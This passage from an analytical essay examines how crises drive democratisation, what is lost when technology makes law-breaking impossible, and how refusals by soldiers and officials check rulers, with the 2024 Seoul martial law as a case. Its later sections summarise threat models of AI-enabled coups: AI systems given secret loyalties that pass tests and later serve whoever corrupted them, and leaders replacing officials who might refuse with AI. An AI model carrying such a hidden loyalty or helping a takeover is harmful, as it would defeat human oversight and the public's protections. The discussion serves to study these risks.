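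Acemoglu and Robinson make two simplifications that matter especially for monitoring. They treat the poor as a single player, which sets aside the problem Granovetter and Kuran address, that each person may stay at home because the others might. They also assume that nobody can take the vote back, because people are hard to exclude once they have formed political parties. If surveillance let rulers break up parties easily, they could grant the vote in a crisis and cancel it afterwards. People who foresaw this would not trust a promise of votes any more than a promise of money.

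### Crises and the vote in Europe

During the 1850s, a quiet period in Britain, Lord John Russell tried several times to extend the vote to better-off workers, but most of the House of Commons saw no need for it. A sharp economic downturn followed, and riots broke out in Hyde Park in July 1866. Parliament passed the Second Reform Act the next year, raising the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. In Sweden, Conservatives defeated a proposal for full male suffrage in 1917 but gave way after the economic crisis and workers' protests of 1918, while revolutions were under way in Russia and Germany.

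Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that Enlightenment ideas or competition for votes explain why elites shared power. The spread of Enlightenment ideas would not easily explain why elites in Sweden and Germany took so much longer to do so than those in Britain and France. The 1867 act was also a poor way for Disraeli's Conservatives to win votes, because it increased the electorate by 145 per cent in the boroughs and only 45 per cent in the counties, where their support was concentrated. They lost the next election.

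Their evidence for the earlier Reform Act of 1832 is more disputed. They quote the prime minister, Earl Grey, telling Parliament that the principle of his reform was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, argues that they misinterpret Grey's statements and make other errors in presenting the evidence. Their case for 1867 relies on different sources.

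Starting with successful reforms and tracing their causes also leaves out the crises that led to no reform. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* notes that in most cases there were also large demonstrations that led to no obvious reform. A better test would start with the shocks and look at what followed.

### Democracy after drought

Rainfall is useful for studying shocks because governments cannot control it. In *Rain and the Democratic Window of Opportunity*, Brückner and Ciccone (2011) studied whether political institutions in sub-Saharan Africa changed after unusually dry years. Their data covered 1980 to 2004 and had 955 observations, each for one country in one year. To isolate the effect of rain, they controlled for fixed differences between countries, each country's long-term trend and events that affected the whole region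 at once.

When a country's rainfall was 10 per cent lower, its income per person fell by 0.79 per cent in the same year. Its Polity score, which measures democracy from −10 to +10, then rose by 0.146 points on average. An autocracy's chance of becoming a democracy, normally 3.6 per cent a year, rose by 1.25 percentage points, or about a third.

If rain affects politics only by changing incomes, these figures also give the effect of a temporary loss of income. Brückner and Ciccone estimate that a 1 per cent fall in income raises the chance of a democratic transition by 1.3 percentage points, and that a recession raises it by 23.5 points. They find some support for the assumption, since rainfall affected both income and democracy in the more agricultural countries but had no statistically significant effect on either in countries less dependent on farming.

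Still, the assumption could be wrong. Brückner and Ciccone mention that floods can block roads, which makes it harder for people to organise, and that droughts lead rural families to send young men to the cities, where organising may be easier. The sample also includes only about 25 transitions, or 3.6 per cent of the 700 relevant observations.

A simple comparison of income and democracy, without rainfall, shows almost no relationship. Brückner and Ciccone reply that African income data are poor and that their theory concerns temporary losses, which a simple comparison mixes with permanent ones. Both points are reasonable, but they leave the result heavily dependent on the rainfall data. The main analysis combines satellite readings with rain gauges. When the researchers used only gauge data, rainfall had no significant effect on income in the same period. They think this is probably because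 the average number of gauges per country had fallen from 40 in the 1960s to 8 after 2000.

In *Economic Shocks and Democratization in Africa*, Barron, Miguel and Satyanath (2014) re-examined the claim that crises lead to democracy, writing that the 2011 study appears to offer strong support for it. *Rainfall Agricultural Output and Persistent Democratization* finds a U-shaped relationship between rainfall and democratisation in the world's most agricultural countries, with more democratisation after either very dry or very wet conditions. This fits the income explanation, because too much rain can also ruin a harvest, but it is harder to explain by the idea that dry roads help protesters. The political effect also lasts after farm output has recovered.

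An earlier version, *Democratic Tipping Points* (2020), explains how a temporary shock could have a lasting effect. Most countries may be far from regime change most of the time, but if a few are at a critical juncture when a drought comes, it can tip them into democracy. These countries resemble Granovetter's second crowd, in which one slightly lower threshold would have been enough for the riot to spread.

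### Frequent unrest in imperial Russia

Studies of rainfall can show whether change follows a bad year, but not whether people gain more power when they pose a threat more often. Dower and colleagues studied the second question using evidence from Russia. Defeat in the Crimean War had exposed Russia's weakness and increased peasant unrest. Tsar Alexander II, who feared a peasant rebellion, argued in 1856 that the state should end serfdom before the serfs ended it themselves, and he abolished it in 1861. Three years later he created elected local assemblies, called zemstvos, which could levy taxes and spend money on schools and health care.

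The law gave peasants a fixed share of the seats in each assembly, and the share varied greatly across 365 districts. Dower and colleagues compared each district's share with the frequency of peasant unrest there between 1851 and 1863. Records of unrest are imperfect, and some other local condition might have influenced both unrest and the allocation of seats, so the researchers used two older features of each district that made unrest more likely, the extent of serfdom and of religious division.

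Peasants got fewer zemstvo seats in districts where they had rebelled more often. Acemoglu and Robinson's model predicts this result, whereas most theories of reform imply the opposite. But other evidence fits the model's explanation less well. If elites use money to pacify people they have given no power, unrest should have increased redistribution more in districts without zemstvos. Dower and colleagues used the growth of rural schools to measure redistribution and found that its relationship with unrest was more negative in those districts.

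The government may simply have been unwilling to give seats to peasants it feared. That would also help explain why the law left out western border regions where unrest was common, although many of these had other forms of local government. If so, frequent unrest can leave people with less power for a reason unrelated to the credibility of promises, and it is much less clear that rarer crises would force a government to share power.

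### Crises that take rights away

People can quickly lose what they win in a crisis, as they did in France. The revolution of 1848 brought universal male suffrage, but in 1850 new restrictions took the vote from 2.8 million men, and in 1851 Louis-Napoleon seized power in a coup. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge in *A Theory of Political Transitions* that the military in Latin America often staged coups to reduce redistribution. Crises also give governments a reason to claim emergency powers, which they may keep after the emergency ends.

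In the threshold model, a shock can help opponents of democracy as well as its supporters. Army officers considering a coup also want to know how many others will join, and a recession can lower their thresholds just as it can lower strikers'. In Africa, Brückner and Ciccone found no significant effect of rainfall on coups in democracies, and in an earlier version of the paper, covering 41 countries, they found none on transitions from democracy to autocracy. This is mildly reassuring, but the published study had only 255 observations of democracies, too few to rule out a substantial effect.

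Other crises bring material concessions without political rights. After the communist victory in China, fear of similar revolutions led South Korea and Taiwan to redistribute land, but neither became a democracy for decades. People who received land were better off, but the rulers still made the political decisions.

### Reform without a crisis

Some people have gained rights without threatening a revolution. British suffragettes cut telegraph lines and bombed railway stations, but Acemoglu and Robinson do not think the suffragettes could have overthrown the state. The two attribute women's suffrage mainly to changing social values, and add that it did not greatly affect redistribution from rich to poor. On this view, elites may grant a right because they come to think it fair, at least when they lose little by granting it. They may be less willing to grant a right that would remove them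 from office.

Rival members of an elite may also want elections for their own reasons. *A Theory of Minimalist Democracy* (2016) presents a model in which competitive elections let them share power better than the alternatives do, even when citizens pose no threat of rebellion. This challenges the idea that democracy always needs a crisis. But the model depends on the rivals having a reason to share power, and a faction with sole control of a comprehensive monitoring system might have none.

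In *A Theory of Elite-Initiated Democratization, Illustrated With the Case of Myanmar*, Fearon and Francois (2026) consider dictators who open up to reduce the risk of a violent rebellion, and perhaps to gain more aid, trade and foreign support. Fearon and Francois conclude that the old elite shares power in these transitions but keeps control in practice. Myanmar's army allowed an elected government to take office, then overthrew it in 2021.

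Denmark's king may have chosen reform freely in 1848 and still have been influenced by revolutions nearby. *Democracy by Mistake* (2020), which examines every democratisation between 1800 and 2015, cites Frederick VII's acceptance of constitutional monarchy that year as a conscious choice. Democratic Audit, however, lists Denmark among the countries that reformed after the 1848 revolutions in France and parts of Germany. *Democracy by Mistake* finds that most other cases are less clear-cut, and its title points to the role of rulers' errors. Better monitoring and forecasting could make those errors rarer even if droughts and wars were just as frequent.

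### Power without disaster

These exceptions show that not every reform needs a shock. The evidence supports only the claim that temporary shocks sometimes let people win lasting changes that their rulers would otherwise refuse. Nobody has observed a country without shocks, so the prediction that its rulers would concede nothing comes from theory.

This also doesn't justify letting disasters happen. Brückner and Ciccone's estimate implies about one additional transition to democracy for every 80 cases in which a country has 10 per cent less rain for a year. People would lose income in all 80, and some of the new democracies might not last.

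In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the elite share power when they believe the poor could act together and win. A crisis can create that belief, but so can people's ability to strike, organise and vote in an ordinary year. Preventing shocks is therefore much more dangerous where people cannot do these things. If a government only prevented the military defeat, Granovetter's second crowd would stay quiet, but the first could still act. If it also stopped every instigator, neither crowd would act, even if everyone in the square privately wanted to.

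## What is lost when a forbidden act is made impossible instead of punished?

A government that wants to stop people from driving above 70 miles an hour or gathering in the main square can enforce its rule in four ways. It can punish some of the people who break it, punish all of them instantly, design cars and streets so that nobody can break it, or lock up the people it expects to break it. Any of these might leave the square empty, but they differ in what someone who thinks the rule is wrong can still do about it.

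### Four ways to enforce one rule

| Method | Who can still break the rule | Who decides the case | When a court sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment after the act | Anyone, often without getting caught | A police officer, then a prosecutor, then a judge or jury | After the act, usually before the penalty |
| Certain, instant punishment | Anyone willing to accept the penalty | A machine, unless the person appeals | After the penalty, if the person appeals |
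| Physical or digital prevention | People who can defeat the device | Lawmakers and engineers, in advance | Only if somebody sues over the device |
| Detention on a prediction | Anyone the prediction missed | Whoever makes the forecast and the official who acts on it | Before or after the detention, if the law requires a hearing |

When a law is enforced by punishment, several people can decline to apply it. A police officer may wave on a driver who is rushing an injured passenger to hospital, a prosecutor may drop the case against a peaceful marcher, and a jury may acquit. In *Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement* (2008), the law professor Jonathan Zittrain argues that such discretion has always kept the law's limits flexible, and considers what happens when technology removes that flexibility.

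Schneier and Penney (2026) argue in *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* that AI could make punishment certain and instant for almost any rule. They compare the coming systems to speed cameras that would also catch litterers and jaywalkers and fine them on the spot. People could still disobey. A rich driver might treat the fine as a toll, and ten thousand marchers might pay theirs and protest anyway. Prison would limit disobedience more than fines would, because prisoners cannot march again the next day.

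The law professor Michael Rich contrasts a traffic-light camera, which gives drivers a reason not to run a red light, with a device that prevents them from running it by braking the car. In *Should We Make Crime Impossible?* (2013), he calls the braking device an "impossibility structure", meaning a government measure that makes a crime practically impossible for everyone, without a court first finding that anyone is likely to commit it. For a banned assembly, the equivalent might be trains that skip the nearest station and phones that do not deliver the invitation.

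Detention based on a prediction singles out individuals. Courts already restrict people they consider likely to offend, for example by ordering a convicted drunk driver to fit an ignition interlock, which tests the driver's breath before the car will start. In Rich's view, the court's finding justifies the restriction. But if the detainee has done nothing, the court has only a forecast to examine. Suppose the police hold a hundred people on the eve of a march and the march does not happen. Nobody can then tell which of them would have stayed at home anyway. Detention also stops people from doing much more than breaking one rule.

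### When software enforces the law

In the 1990s the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued that software can regulate behaviour as law does. *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?* (Ződi and Bódig, 2025) quotes his description of the internet's hardware and software as constraints on how people can behave. Lessig compared them to architecture. A speed bump slows cars without a police officer or a judge, and a program can likewise stop people from copying a song.

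Zittrain applied this idea to devices that manufacturers can alter after selling them. In 2006 a Texas court ruled that the satellite company EchoStar had infringed a patent on video recorders, and ordered it to disable the recording function in most of the boxes already in customers' homes. The order was on hold during an appeal when Zittrain wrote, but EchoStar could have obeyed it by sending a software update. Courts had long let officials raid warehouses of counterfeit goods, but officials didn't go from house to house collecting fake handbags. Software updates made it cheap to enforce a right against millions of owners, which had previously been too expensive.

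Complete enforcement also applies the enforcer's mistakes completely, a danger Zittrain calls the "lock-in of mistakes". The American government once sponsored a service to help Iranians bypass their government's internet censorship. To stop them using it for pornography, the service blocked every site with "ass" in its name, including the State Department's site for its embassies. Somebody would soon notice that error, but a mistake that destroys the evidence is harder to correct. If the censors who once banned *Candide* and *Ulysses* had been able to erase every copy, lifting the bans later would not have brought the books back.

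Brownsword (2019), in *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented*, uses the term "technological management" for measures that restrict what people can do in practice, whatever the law says. He places regulatory technologies on a spectrum from soft to hard. Surveillance cameras are soft because drivers can still speed in front of them. Devices that hold every new car to the speed limit, which the European Union was then proposing, are hard. Ződi and Bódig likewise think that a rule guides people only if they have a practical way to break it.

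Brownsword acknowledges that using technology to make forbidden acts impossible is not entirely new, since people did something similar when they first fitted locks to their doors. But a homeowner's lock protects one house, and other homeowners can decide whether to fit one. A government mandate can put the same restriction in every car or phone, and a remote update can change it overnight.

### Why moral change may need law-breaking

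In June 2013, just after newspapers revealed the American surveillance programme PRISM, the cryptographer Moxie Marlinspike made an influential argument that it should remain possible to break the law. When Marlinspike (2013) wrote *We Should All Have Something To Hide*, Minnesota had just legalised same-sex marriage, although its sodomy laws had effectively made homosexuality illegal until 2001. Washington and Colorado had just legalised marijuana. Marlinspike argues that these reforms would probably never have happened if, since the 1850s, the police there had immediately caught and jailed everyone who broke the law, because nobody there would have used marijuana or seen a same-sex relationship.

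We can set out the reasoning in four steps:

1. A majority sometimes forbids things that it would accept if it knew more about them.
2. People learn about a forbidden practice largely by trying it or by seeing what happens to others who do.
3. If enforcement is perfect, nobody tries it.
4. The majority therefore never gets the evidence that would change its mind, and the law stays.

Free speech lets people argue for a practice without engaging in it, but Marlinspike considers discussion a poor substitute for experience, because what people want depends on what they have known. Someone who has never met a same-sex couple can follow an argument for letting them marry and still be unable to picture the marriage. On this view, a government that fully protected speech but enforced every law perfectly would remove much of what makes debate persuasive.

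Marlinspike also considers what happens if the state sees everything but punishes selectively. American federal criminal law runs to about 27,000 pages, and just possessing an undersized lobster can be a crime. With a complete record of everyone's life, officials could find an offence by almost anyone they wanted to punish. They might ignore most marijuana smokers and prosecute only the ones who criticised the government. Marijuana use would survive and might become accepted, but political opponents would lose the protection of the law.

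The security technologist Bruce Schneier developed the argument in his book *Data and Goliath*. In a passage reproduced in *Mass Surveillance Silences Minority Opinions*, he says there has to be a period when a practice is still illegal but increasingly tolerated, so that people can decide it "wasn't so bad". Schneier (2018), in *How Surveillance Inhibits Freedom of Expression*, adds that this period requires privacy, because nobody knows which acts that are illegal now will later become causes. He also thinks surveillance encourages societies to make more things illegal, so people would have more bans to overturn when doing so was already harder.

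By July 2026, Schneier and the legal scholar Jon Penney were describing three stages in which a practice goes from immoral and illegal, to moral but still illegal, to moral and legal. They say a counterculture has to experiment with the practice along the way. Unlike Marlinspike's version, theirs does not require the police to catch anyone, because people who are sufficiently afraid of being watched give up the experiment themselves. Their argument therefore applies to more systems, but it depends on how strongly surveillance chills behaviour.

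Even the people a law protects may learn from violations of it. Zittrain points out that film studios first opposed the video recorder and later made a lot of money from video rentals. When he wrote, media companies were leaving unauthorised clips on YouTube while they worked out whether the clips hurt or helped them. If software had blocked every clip in advance, the companies could not have seen the clips' effect or chosen to leave them up.

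### Test cases, juries and sit-ins

People who break a law can also challenge it in a court that has the power to strike it down. Rich gives three American examples. Courts struck down Virginia's ban on interracial marriage after Mildred and Richard Loving appealed their convictions, Texas's ban on flag burning after the state convicted Gregory Lee Johnson, and its ban on homosexual conduct after it convicted John Geddes Lawrence and Tyrone Garner. If Texas had been able to prevent these acts, there would have been no convictions to appeal.

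People can sometimes sue without breaking a law first, as couples have done after officials refused them a marriage licence. But Rich thinks an American court would almost certainly deny relief to someone who complained only of being unable to commit a crime. A device that blocked lawful speech would be easier to challenge, because American courts strongly disfavour prior restraints, which stop speech before it happens. How much is lost when an act is made impossible therefore depends partly on whether the law lets people challenge a restriction they have had no chance to break.

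A jury can refuse to convict even when the facts are clear. In 1735 a jury in New York acquitted the printer John Peter Zenger of seditious libel, although his lawyer admitted that Zenger had published the offending newspaper. Judges can obstruct unpopular laws too. Zittrain cites the legal scholar William Stuntz, who found that American courts once used rules about searches and evidence to make it harder to enforce laws such as those against heresy and sedition. If a machine stops the newspaper from being printed, there is no trial in which a jury or judge could block the law.

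Juries are worth keeping because their discretion lets them block bad laws, but it has also let them set aside good ones, even for terrible crimes. In 1955 an all-white jury in Mississippi acquitted two men of murdering Emmett Till, a black fourteen-year-old, and the men later admitted in a magazine interview that they had killed him. A device that had stopped them would have done more for justice than that jury did.

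Civil disobedience means openly breaking a law in protest, often while accepting the penalty. Civil-rights activists staged sit-ins where trespass laws were used against them, and opponents of the Vietnam War burned their draft cards. Rich observes that the illegality of such acts can be a critical part of their message. Even certain punishment does not necessarily stop people who intend to accept arrest, but making the act impossible does. If a café's door will not unlock for protesters, there is no sit-in or arrest for newspapers to photograph.

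Prevention can also hide the law from the people it restricts. Trials take place in public, where people can object to the law as well as the verdict. But someone whose phone silently fails to deliver a message may not realise that anything is missing, or that the government is responsible. Rich adds that once an act becomes impossible, people may come to think of it as "not done" and press others to agree. He counts this as a benefit when the law is good, but the same process would also give a bad law supporters who had never seen the alternative.

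### How laws change when nobody breaks them

Legislatures can also change rules that people have little opportunity to break, so Schneier and Penney go too far when they say that social progress becomes impossible if surveillance chills this kind of experiment. In the 1970s American regulators briefly required new cars to have a device that prevented anyone from driving without a seat belt. Brownsword reports an official estimate that the device would save 7,000 lives and prevent 340,000 injuries a year, but the public hated it, and Congress forbade regulators to require it. Drivers encountered the device whenever they started the car, so they knew they disliked it without having to defeat it.

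Women in nineteenth-century Britain could hardly break the rule against voting, since officials would not normally accept their ballots. Parliament eventually changed the rule, so people need not break a particular rule to get it changed. But the suffragettes broke many other laws during their campaign, so people may still need to be able to break some rule.

Marlinspike's examples support his argument less clearly than they seem to. Couples in Minnesota could not break the ban on same-sex marriage by themselves, because a legal marriage required the state's cooperation. By the time the state let them marry, their relationships had been lawful for twelve years, so their neighbours could have learned from them without anyone breaking the law. The argument is stronger for the earlier stage, when the relationships themselves were crimes. Washington and Colorado also had lawful use to learn from,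 since they had allowed medical marijuana for more than a decade before they allowed recreational use. A legislature that suspects a ban is mistaken can authorise a trial, though it may never suspect this if nobody has broken the ban.

People can also learn from other countries. Zittrain expects disagreement between governments to be the main protection against perfectly enforced mistakes, because something banned in one country may survive in another. Remembering life before a ban helps too. The Americans who repealed Prohibition in 1933 had been able to buy alcohol legally until 1920. A mistaken ban is therefore hardest to correct when it covers the whole world and nobody alive remembers life without it. A world government that banned more than the civilisation-threatening acts Bostrom has in mind could leave people with no other country to learn from.

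Marlinspike offers a thought experiment and some examples of successful reform, but these cannot show how often law-breaking improves the law. Law-breaking sometimes persuades people to make the law stricter. American legislatures increased the penalties for drunk driving over several decades, while drunk drivers kept killing thousands of people a year. This supports the view that violations provide evidence about a law, but the evidence can favour the ban. A society that prevented every violation would also find it harder to remember why its good laws were good, and Rich worries that its citizens would then learn less about right and wrong from criminal law.

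### What uniform enforcement can correct

Selective enforcement can keep a bad law alive. If the police arrest poor marijuana smokers and ignore rich ones, the people with most influence over the law have little reason to change it. Prevention gives the police no such choice. Stanford CIS (2010), an internet and society research centre at Stanford Law School, lists Neil Katyal, Elizabeth Joh and Edward Cheng among the scholars who favour more regulation by design because they consider it less discriminatory or more effective. Rich adds that prevention spares innocent people from police stops. At sobriety checkpoints, where the police stop drivers without individual suspicion, only about 1 per cent of drivers are arrested.

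Uniform enforcement may also create pressure for repeal. Rich points out that people may accept a law because they do not expect full enforcement, and may resist it once they can no longer break it. Drivers who tolerate a low speed limit while ignoring it might demand a higher one if their cars could not exceed the current limit.

This pressure depends on who feels the restriction. The seat-belt device annoyed new-car buyers across the country, including people Congress could not easily ignore. A ban on same-sex relationships burdens a minority however evenly the state enforces it, and most of the majority would notice no change in their own lives if enforcement became perfect. Uniform enforcement is therefore most likely to lead to the correction of laws that inconvenience many voters. It helps much less with laws that most voters never feel, which are the laws for which Marlinspike's argument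 matters most.

### Which laws need to remain breakable

Murder is a good candidate for prevention, as Zittrain says, because few people would choose to tolerate it. Society does not need more murders to find out whether the ban is a mistake. Killing a tyrant is arguably an exception, but a weak reason to leave everyone else unprotected. The argument from moral change is even weaker against preventing the kind of pathogen attack that worries Bostrom.

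People lose the ability to do innocent things that a preventive system would also block. Rich suggests that databases of purchases could stop people from buying the ingredients for explosives, but many of those ingredients have lawful uses. Engineers can write a speed limit into software more easily than a law that depends on what someone intended. A narrow ban can also require very broad monitoring. To stop murder plots, a system might have to listen to every conversation, as the High-tech Panopticon would.

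Some writers think people should remain able to commit even serious crimes. Brownsword suggests that communities might choose not to use technological management to prevent core crimes, partly to leave room for moral development. Zittrain worries that in a completely controlled environment nobody could tell whether good behaviour came from character or compulsion. These concerns are a good reason not to control everything, but a poor reason to leave murder possible, because the victim's life matters more than the killer's chance to show restraint, and people can develop good character in many less dangerous ways.

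Michael Rich accepts perfect prevention for strict-liability crimes, which do not require proof of a guilty state of mind, but thinks that for most offences it would threaten freedom of thought (quoted in Elon University's *Michael Rich publishes op-ed in The New York Times*). This is a serious objection to a drug that suppresses criminal desires, though a much weaker one to a lock, which leaves people free to want what is locked away.

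The argument from moral change has only a little force for drink-driving and speed limits. Accidents involving drunk drivers killed more than 10,000 Americans in 2009, and few people regard drunk driving as a moral experiment. The legal limit could still be too strict or too lax, and if cars would not start for drivers just above it, researchers would lose some of the data they need to find out. But they could study places with different limits. Cars could also have an emergency override. Rich notes that any override invites abuse, but the state could record each use and punish abuse afterwards.

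The argument is much stronger for private acts between consenting adults. If a ban on such an act is mistaken, the best evidence comes from people who break it and live well, and perfect prevention would eliminate that evidence. Legislators can't just exempt harmless acts, because people often disagree about which acts are harmless. Many supporters of sodomy laws sincerely believed that homosexuality damaged society. But legislators can compare the harm each mistake would do. Leaving a justified ban on a private relationship breakable does limited damage, while making an unjustified one unbreakable could deprive millions of people of a partner for life. For a pathogen, leaving a justified ban breakable is the more harmful mistake.

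Laws against assembling, striking or publishing differ from other laws because people use these activities to change laws. Voters who think a speed limit is wrong can march against it, even if their cars prevent them from exceeding it. If the government prevents the march as well, they lose a way to challenge both the speed limit and the ban on marching. Ten thousand people who were sure to be punished could still fill the square and pay the fine, but if the government made gathering impossible, they could not do so even if all of them were willing to go to prison.

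## What happens when soldiers, officials and courts can no longer refuse?

A president who wants soldiers to close the parliament needs clerks to approve the helicopter flights, pilots to fly them and officers to lead the troops inside. If enough of these people refuse, the parliament stays open. Judges can also refuse to approve what a government wants, and companies can refuse to supply it. Each of these groups is an institutional check because the government needs its cooperation and the group can withhold it. A government might get around these checks by watching these people, replacing them with machines or hiding what it does from them.

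### Why even total rule needs helpers

In *Reflections on Violence*, the political theorist Hannah Arendt (1969) argued that better weapons made little difference to a government's chances of surviving a revolution. Governments had always been far better armed than their subjects, she pointed out, yet revolutions succeeded when soldiers and police stopped obeying. In the Hungarian Revolution, weapons changed hands within a few hours. During the 1968 student revolt in France, President Charles de Gaulle went to see his generals at night. On Arendt's account, he had to win their support with concessions because commands would not have been enough.

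Arendt distinguished power, which comes from people acting together, from violence, which relies on weapons. She argued that even rulers who use violence need other people's support. Slave masters were always outnumbered by their slaves, and they kept control because they were organised and stood by one another. Totalitarian rulers needed a secret police and its informers. The one exception Arendt allowed was robot soldiers, which could replace the people a ruler depends on and let one man destroy anyone he pleased by pushing a button.

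Arendt also cited a prediction that robots would make human soldiers obsolete "within a very few years". Armies still depend on people more than half a century later, so any date for such a change deserves suspicion. But her argument is about what would follow if it happened. Like Sharp, she thought rulers depend on other people's cooperation, and she identified robot soldiers as a technology that could end that dependence.

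### Refusals in Seoul

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law at 22:27 on 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) describes how several officers slowed them down. The troops' helicopters needed permission from Colonel Kim Moon-sang to cross Seoul's airspace, and he refused three times because nobody would clearly explain the purpose of the flight. The troops arrived at 23:40, about 40 minutes later than they otherwise would have. At 01:02, the lawmakers who had reached the building voted to call for an end to martial law. Without Kim's refusals, the troops would have had about two hours to stop the vote, instead of 80 minutes.

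Other people refused too. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, who had orders to bring lawmakers out of the assembly, told his troops not to cross a bridge on the way there. Seven military lawyers objected to an order to seize the election commission's servers. The soldiers who went to the commission stalled, partly by eating instant noodles at a nearby convenience store, according to The Korea Times (2024). The deputy head of the intelligence service disregarded a phone call from the president telling him to help with arrests.

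Some South Korean soldiers and officials obeyed one order but refused another. Bloomberg's *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers* (2024) reports that Kwak Jong-keun, the head of the special forces, sent troops to parliament but says he defied an order to drag lawmakers out. The national police chief sent officers to the assembly but did not cooperate with orders to arrest its members. Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea* records that in February 2026 a court sentenced the police chief to 12 years in prison and Yoon to life for insurrection. Both the prosecution and the defence appealed.

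These accounts call for caution. Kwak described his refusal on an opposition lawmaker's YouTube channel after the plan had failed, when he had good reason to distance himself from it. Semafor's *South Korea's military resisted martial law attempt* (2024) suggests that soldiers may have moved slowly because they knew that participants in earlier coups had faced prosecution. Citizens and lawmakers also barricaded the entrances, and the trial court did not consider the plan very sophisticated. Nobody can say whether the vote would have gone ahead if every officer had obeyed. But the refusals delayed the operation without any single officer having to defeat it alone.

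### Watching officials

Officials can refuse quietly because their superiors do not see everything they do. A civil servant can lose a file, leak a memo or take a month over a day's work. Nagawa (2026) argues in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* that AI is making this kind of refusal harder to hide. Governments now gather more information about their own staff, and AI can link and search files that different offices used to keep apart. Leaders can then identify and punish large numbers of people they consider disloyal.

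Such a system might have changed little if Yoon had switched it on at midnight. Phone data could have shown his commanders that the soldiers were buying noodles, but the commanders would still have needed other soldiers to send. The system would have been more useful a year earlier, because Yoon could have read colonels' messages, seen which orders they had questioned, and used that to choose who would control the airspace that night.

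The predictions would not need to be very accurate. Suppose an agency has 10,000 officials, and 200 of them would obstruct an illegal order. A system finds 90 per cent of the 200 and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. The leader then has a list of 670 names, 490 of them wrongly flagged. A court could not fairly convict people on such evidence. But a leader who cared only about loyalty could dismiss all 670, lose less than 7 per cent of the staff and leave only 20 people who would obstruct the order. Dismissing innocent officials might even help the leader by frightening the rest.

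Watching officials makes refusal riskier for them, but the leader still needs officials. Dismissing those who would refuse works best when there are few of them. If half an agency would refuse, dismissing them all would leave the leader without a working agency. Purges that go too far can also harm the ruler. Arendt thought that Stalin's successors relaxed the terror because they realised that continuing it would paralyse the country. And as long as people read the reports on officials and carry out the dismissals, some of those people may refuse too.

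### Replacing officials

Machines that do the officials' work would remove that need. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power. They identify three dangers:

- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to that leader.
- Someone who helps build the systems could give them a secret loyalty. They would pass their tests, enter military service and later act for whoever had corrupted them.
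- The leaders of an AI project could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan a takeover, break into computers or design weapons.

A coup might not require a fully automated army. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the other forces stayed in their barracks. A leader could therefore automate the few units and offices that matter most and leave people in the rest. Monitoring would help the leader choose which jobs to automate by showing which are held by people who might refuse.

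Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* gives South Korea as an example of what governments could lose. As AI replaces bureaucrats, officers and soldiers, nobody would be left to refuse an unlawful order or carry it out slowly. Replacing them would also remove the friction of a large bureaucracy, which limits what leaders can do even when nobody objects. Building AI systems that do what their operators want does not solve this problem, because an operator may want a coup.

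In East Germany, about 1 per cent of the population informed for the secret police, on top of its full-time staff. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, gives his personal views in Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*. He imagines that AI agents have replaced the staff of the American tax agency, and that its leaders order audits of their political enemies. Each agent receives one ordinary-looking file. A human auditor goes home, reads the news and may notice that everyone being audited belongs to the opposition. An agent that runs only for the length of its task might never find out, even if it would refuse to take part in persecution.

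However, automation does not always remove refusal. If software had controlled Seoul's airspace under a rule that military flights must state their purpose, it would have turned the helicopters away, as Colonel Kim did. It would have done so every time, whereas another colonel might have given in. The danger comes from systems whose rules a leader can change during the crisis. Some researchers therefore want to train government AI to follow the law as well as its instructions.

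Governments are still far from replacing everyone who could refuse. Forethought cites reports that the American military used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in its raid to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and to help with targeting in Iran. In both operations, people still gave orders and others carried them out. But Forethought also points out that the only American limit on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive, which the government could withdraw at any time.

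### Suing over secret surveillance

A court can rule against a government only if somebody brings a case, and people who do not know the government is watching them may be unable to bring one. The leading American example is *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013). Lawyers, journalists and human-rights groups challenged a 2008 law that let the government intercept the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate warrant for each target. Their work involved talking to people the government was likely to target, so they expected it to collect their calls and emails too.

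American federal courts hear a case only if the person suing has suffered an injury or is about to suffer one, a requirement known as standing. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that the plaintiffs had not met it. To be injured, the majority reasoned, they needed five things to happen:

1. The government would have to target the people they talked to.
2. It would have to use the 2008 law instead of some other power.
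3. The secret court that oversees such surveillance would have to approve.
4. The interception would have to succeed.
5. The plaintiffs would have to be taking part in the conversations that the government intercepted.

The plaintiffs could not prove any of this because the government kept its targets secret. Some had spent money travelling to meet their contacts in person, but the majority held that people cannot get standing by paying to avoid a harm they merely fear. It also rejected the idea of having the government tell a judge in private whether it was watching them, because a terrorist could then sue and learn from the court's decision whether he was a target. The four dissenters thought it very likely, as a matter of common sense, that the government would intercept at least some of the plaintiffs' conversations.

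The majority had a reasonable worry about terrorists, and it denied that its decision would put the law beyond review. It said, for example, that defendants could challenge the surveillance after prosecutors disclosed that they were using evidence from it. But prosecutors had not been telling such defendants where the evidence came from, and began to do so only later in 2013.

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, leaked documents to journalists, including an order for a telephone company to hand over its customers' call records in bulk. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) was a customer, so it could now show that the government had collected its records. In 2015 an appeals court let the ACLU sue and held that Congress had never authorised the bulk collection. The judges could rule on the collection only after an insider had refused to keep it secret.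 If AI agents that never leak did the insider's work, a court might get no such case. Windows on Theory makes the related point that without Snowden the public might never have heard of the agency's overreach.

### New uses for old powers

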